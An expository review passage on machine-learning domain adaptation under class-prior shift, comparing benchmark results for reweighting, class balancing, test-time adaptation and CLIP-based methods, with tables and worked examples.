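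Scores that use unlabelled target data are an alternative to held-out source accuracy as a guide to target performance. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores with the accuracy that the models actually reached. Circular validation, which adapts to the target and back again, had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy. Source accuracy reweighted towards the target had a correlation of 0.56, and the confidence of the target predictions had almost none. Even the better scores were unreliable for individual models, since a model with a score near 1 could have an accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%.

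Choosing settings without target labels reduces accuracy more for some methods than for others. When Lalou and colleagues chose settings this way, two versions of optimal transport lost up to 10% accuracy. The reported results are still slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked each method's scoring rule based on average target accuracy across all the real datasets.

### Balancing the classes, then reweighting

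Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections into a procedure that works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Resample the source so that all classes are equally common.
2. At the start of each epoch, predict the class of every target case and resample the target so that the predicted classes are equally common.
3. Run one epoch of the adaptation method on the two balanced samples, then return to step 2 until training ends.
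4. Estimate the target prior π̂ from held-out source cases and held-out, unlabelled target cases.
5. Multiply each class probability by the estimated prior of that class and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Steps 1 to 3 are meant to remove the difference in priors, so that the method only has to deal with the change in P(X|Y). Step 5 puts the target prior back. If the trained classifier gives a patient a 30% chance of infection and the estimated prior is 0.80, the corrected probability is

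0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.63

Step 4 uses a variant of the confusion-matrix estimator that is more stable when the classifier is weak because it penalizes weights that differ from 1.

The balancing in step 2 depends on accurate predictions. Suppose that 90% of target patients are infected and the classifier correctly labels 80% of each class. Then 69% of the patients it labels uninfected are infected. Making the two predicted groups equally large reduces the true share of infected patients from 90% to only 83%, far from the intended 50%. With a classifier that correctly labels 95% of each class, the share falls to 66%. If adaptation improves the classifier, the balance also improves, but early mistakes can reinforce themselves.

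### The results in 2023

Without prior shift, most methods improved on the source-only classifier. Under the most severe prior shift, every image method except Noisy Student fell below it on average. The two corrections often recovered 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under large prior shifts and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the prior stayed the same.

Averaged over all severities, the accuracies on the eleven image datasets were:

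| Method | Uncorrected | Reweighted | Balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9 | 69.0 | – | – |
| BN-adapt | 69.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| TENT | 69.7 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| CDANN | 71.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.1 |

These gains look small because the averages include settings where the prior hardly changed. For FixMatch, which had the best average, reweighting alone did as well as both corrections together. Training the source-only baseline on randomly altered images raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 68.9%, a larger gain than the corrections gave any method in the table.

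On text and tables, the ranking was different. Each cell below gives the accuracy before and after correction, which for the source-only classifier means reweighting alone:

| Method | Toxic comments | Income | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 86.8 → 89.1 | 77.4 → 80.0 | 57.6 → 59.0 |
| DANN | 86.6 → 88.8 | 77.2 → 79.4 | 56.4 → 59.2 |
| CDANN | 86.9 → 88.9 | 78.1 → 80.4 | 56.7 → 59.9 |
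| Self-training | 87.4 → 88.6 | 78.3 → 80.8 | 57.4 → 57.9 |

On tabular data, CDANN with both corrections did best overall. For text, Garg and colleagues name the reweighted source-only classifier as the best choice, although self-training with reweighting but no balancing reached 89.3%. The text result comes from a single dataset, so it is weak evidence about language tasks in general. In all three columns, correcting the source-only classifier's prior gave a larger gain than any uncorrected adaptation method.

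FixMatch with both corrections, the best method overall, did worse than the plain source-only classifier on satellite images taken in different years, reaching 66.7% accuracy against 69.0%. On the same images, the two corrections together lowered CDANN's accuracy from 60.8% to 55.2%. Balancing was responsible, since reweighting alone raised CDANN's accuracy to 61.9%. A plausible reason is that the predicted classes were inaccurate, so balancing repeated images wrongly assigned to classes that are rare or absent in the target.

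### Methods designed for both shifts

In RLSbench, two adversarial methods with importance weights and the self-training method SENTRY often did worse than the source-only classifier under severe prior shifts. SENTRY compares the network's prediction for a target image with its predictions for several altered copies. If most of the copies get the same prediction as the original, training makes the network more confident about that image, and otherwise it makes the network less confident. SENTRY also balances the predicted classes.

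On the image datasets, importance weights changed the average accuracy of DANN from 70.9% to 70.8% and that of CDANN from 71.4% to 71.5%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found much more improvement in their experiments. With unlimited data, weighting and resampling would have the same effect on adversarial training. Garg and colleagues suggest that they differ in practice because a large network trained for many epochs can fit nearly all its examples whatever their weights, an effect reported in earlier work. The two sets of experiments also created the prior shift differently and used different stopping rules, so the difference in results may have more than one cause.

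SENTRY averaged only 66.1% on images, but the average is misleading. It was about 13 points behind the source-only classifier on four datasets built from ImageNet, where the networks started from random weights, but about 3 points ahead on the other seven. Garg and colleagues found SENTRY's training unstable and traced the problem to the step that makes the network less confident.

They also reran SENTRY on Office-Home with batches of 16 images, as in the original SENTRY paper, instead of 96. When the source was product images and the target was clip art, SENTRY's accuracy fell from 45.8% with the original prior to 27.3% at the most severe setting, while FixMatch with class balancing fell from 45.5% to 37.4%. But with artworks as the target, SENTRY averaged 61.8% and FixMatch 56.6%. Some scores in this experiment seem to be based on very few images. With held-out product images as the target,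 SENTRY's accuracies at the two most severe settings were 83.3% and 87.5%, which would be consistent with one error in six images and one in eight.

### How a label-shift estimator can help when P(X|Y) changes

The estimator in step 4 is biased when the classifier's error rates differ between the domains, but the bias can be smaller than the error from making no correction. In the earlier example, where true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% both rose by five points, the estimated prior was 0.08 too high, whatever the true prior. If the true prior is 0.80, the estimate of 0.88 is still much closer than the 0.50 implied by balanced training data. But the correction makes the prior less accurate when the true value is 0.50, because it adds an error of 0.08 to a prior that was already correct.

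Some changes in P(X|Y) are even less harmful. A blurry camera might lower the true positive rate from 90% to 80% and raise the false positive rate from 10% to 20%. The estimated prior is then 0.75π + 0.125, so a true prior of 0.90 gives an estimate of 0.80, and a true prior of 0.50 gives 0.50. Whatever the true prior, the estimate lies between it and 0.50, so the correction is in the right direction but too small.

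The results for individual datasets fit this account. Reweighting the source-only classifier had these effects:

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | Hospital | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Entity13 | Subtypes within each class | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Visda | Synthetic and real images | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| Office-Home | Product images, artworks, clip art and photographs | 59.4 | 57.9 |
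| DomainNet | Photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art | 50.5 | 48.2 |

Reweighting reduced accuracy on the datasets where the domains look most different and the classifier is weakest. Under these conditions, the error rates change substantially and the estimator amplifies the changes. Ren and colleagues likewise argue that good class weights generally require the difference between the domains to be negligible.

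Adaptation can reduce the problem, because a classifier that works well in the target has error rates closer to its source rates. On image and tabular data, adapted classifiers generally gave better estimates of the prior than the source-only classifier. On Visda, for example, reweighting raised FixMatch's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.5% but lowered the source-only classifier's. On text, adaptation did not improve the estimates. Garg and colleagues also tried a simpler estimate, the average of the classifier's predicted probabilities. It was more accurate than the label-shift estimate at some severities of prior shift and less accurate at others.

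### Kernel and optimal-transport methods

RLSbench has two important gaps. It simulates prior shifts independently of the changes in P(X|Y), but in a real hospital the two may have a common cause. The benchmark also leaves out the 2013 kernel methods and the optimal-transport methods, including MARS and OSTAR.

SKADA-Bench partly fills the second gap. Lalou and colleagues tested 20 methods that work on fixed features, using four simulated datasets and eight real ones with 51 source-target pairs. The two parts of the 2013 method appear as separate entries, one that estimates class weights and one that transforms the features. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

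| Method | Simulated label shift | Simulated conditional shift | Newsgroup posts | Amazon reviews | Office-Home | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 85 | 66 | 59 | 70 | 56 | 54 |
| Kernel class weights | 86 | 64 | 59 | 70 | 56 | 54 |
| Location-scale transformation | 72 | 76 | 97 | 63 | 56 | 55 |
| Optimal transport | 57 | 82 | 76 | 68 | 51 | 61 |
| Linear optimal transport | 73 | 76 | 82 | 70 | 57 | 64 |

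Under conditional shift, optimal transport reached 82%, the same as a classifier trained on labelled target data. Under label shift, it scored 28 points lower than no adaptation because it moved source cases to the wrong class to match the target's class proportions. Class weights avoided that loss but brought almost no improvement on the real datasets. The location-scale transformation gained 38 points on newsgroup posts and lost 7 on Amazon reviews, where Lalou and colleagues note that the class priors differ.

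Simple linear transformations of all the features were the safest choices across the real datasets. Linear optimal transport had an average rank of 4.1, against 10.7 for the source-only classifier. None of the 20 methods combines the kernel class weights with the location-scale transformation, and none of the simulated datasets changes both P(Y) and P(X|Y). The benchmark therefore shows how each part of the 2013 method fails when the other kind of shift occurs, but the full method still lacks an independent test under generalized target shift.

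### Test-time adaptation since 2023

Test-time adaptation has received much of the recent attention because it needs only a trained network and the incoming target cases. The 2025 and 2026 studies do not test FixMatch or CDANN with both corrections, so they cannot confirm or refute the top of the 2023 ranking. They are relevant to the 2023 finding that BN-adapt and TENT are vulnerable to changes in the class prior.

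BN-adapt is vulnerable to changes in class frequencies because they move the overall feature mean, which it subtracts, even when the features within each class stay the same. Suppose an internal feature of the network has a mean of 0 in class A and 10 in class B, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean is 5. The network subtracts this mean, predicts B when the result is positive, and is wrong in 0.6% of cases. Now suppose that 90% of the target cases belong to B and nothing else has changed. BN-adapt subtracts the new mean of 9, so it misclassifies 31% of the cases in class B and 28% of all cases.

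When only the features change, the same methods work well. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities and left the classes balanced. On average, BN-adapt raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and TENT by 13.3. Each did worse than the unadapted network in only 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, all mild corruptions on which that network was already very accurate. In RLSbench, where the CIFAR-10 priors also changed, BN-adapt gained only 0.1 points, but the two corrections raised its accuracy from 89.2% to 92.9%.

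*FRET* (2025) varies both shifts, using corrupted CIFAR-100 images with increasingly unequal classes. The imbalance is the ratio between the most and the least common class. EATA is a version of TENT that skips uncertain and redundant images, and G-FRET is the method that the paper proposes:

| Imbalance | Unadapted | BN-adapt | TENT | EATA | G-FRET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 48.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 51.1 |
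| 10 | 30.4 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 50.3 |

All the methods remained far more accurate than the unadapted network. The corruptions here reduce the network's accuracy far more than the shifts in RLSbench do, and the prior shift is much milder, which may explain why the results seem to contradict RLSbench's. If the class frequencies fall by a constant factor from one class to the next, two random target images have a 2.4% chance of sharing a class at an imbalance of 100, compared with 1% for balanced classes. At RLSbench's most severe setting, that chance would average 67% for 100 classes that were equally common before the shift.

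*SEVA* (2025) reports a test with more extreme imbalance within each batch, and the results agree better with the 2023 result. The test uses corrupted ImageNet images with an infinite imbalance ratio. This ratio describes the class frequencies at each moment of the stream, so the images arrive sorted by class, but every class still appears in the target as a whole. EATA and SAR, a related method that also filters out unreliable images, performed worse than the unadapted network on some corruptions, including frost and defocus blur. Both experiments come from papers that propose a competing method, so they are weaker evidence than an independent benchmark.

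The damage also depends on how a method adapts. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) proposes a correction for the mean of a vision transformer's features and tests it on clean ImageNet images with only the class frequencies changed. A prior shift moves this mean even when P(X|Y) is fixed, so a naive correction could lower accuracy. With an imbalance of 100, accuracy fell by only 0.46 points. However, because there were 1,000 classes, even the most common one made up only about 0.5% of the images.

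### Pretrained vision-language models

CLIP is a widely used vision-language model trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class and choosing the closest description, so it needs no labelled source examples for a new task. Its accuracy without adaptation, called zero-shot accuracy, therefore replaces the source-only baseline. The class frequencies in its training data are generally unknown.

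In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) varied the number of classes in a batch of target images, from 1–4 to all possible classes. They also tested streams in which images of the same class tended to arrive together. Every existing batch-adaptation method they tested fell well below zero-shot accuracy in at least one scenario. Some methods implicitly relied on classes being balanced, and others on only a few being present.

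Their own method, StatA, represents each class by the mean and spread of its image features but anchors them to CLIP's text description. If n is the number of images assigned to class k, the class mean is

μ_k = [n / (n + 1)] × observed mean + [1 / (n + 1)] × text description

In StatA, a class with no target images keeps its text description, while a class with nine takes 90% of its mean from them. This prevents absent classes from drifting towards images of other classes. StatA improved on zero-shot accuracy both with few classes and with all of them, though its developers again ran the test.

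*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods in a common framework and concluded that none is best for every kind of shift. On four variants of ImageNet, such as sketches and artistic renditions, the best method raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.0%. On corrupted images, accuracy was 25.5% without adaptation, 27.4% with that method and 30.9% with the best one. Two methods fell below 5%. The framework can add label shift to any of these datasets by making images of the same class arrive together, but this changes the class frequencies within a batch more than those of the whole target.

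CLIP can also be corrected for the class prior, but the published gains need careful interpretation. In *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2026) assume a uniform source prior and estimate the target prior with EM as images arrive. They also assume that P(X|Y) is fixed, arguing that CLIP's training data are varied enough to cover most targets. Coverage doesn't guarantee this, since a kind of image can occur in the training data and still be much more common in the target. Average accuracy rose from 66.0% to 67.3% on 13 datasets, and from 68.8% to 71.3% on ImageNet.

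However, the method divides CLIP's class probabilities by the estimated prior, whereas the label-shift correction multiplies them by it. Division pushes the predictions towards equal class frequencies. That can help on a fairly balanced benchmark if CLIP favours some classes too often, but the experiments did not systematically vary the priors. On a target where 80% of patients are infected, division would turn a predicted infection probability of 30% into 10%, whereas the label-shift correction would give 63%.
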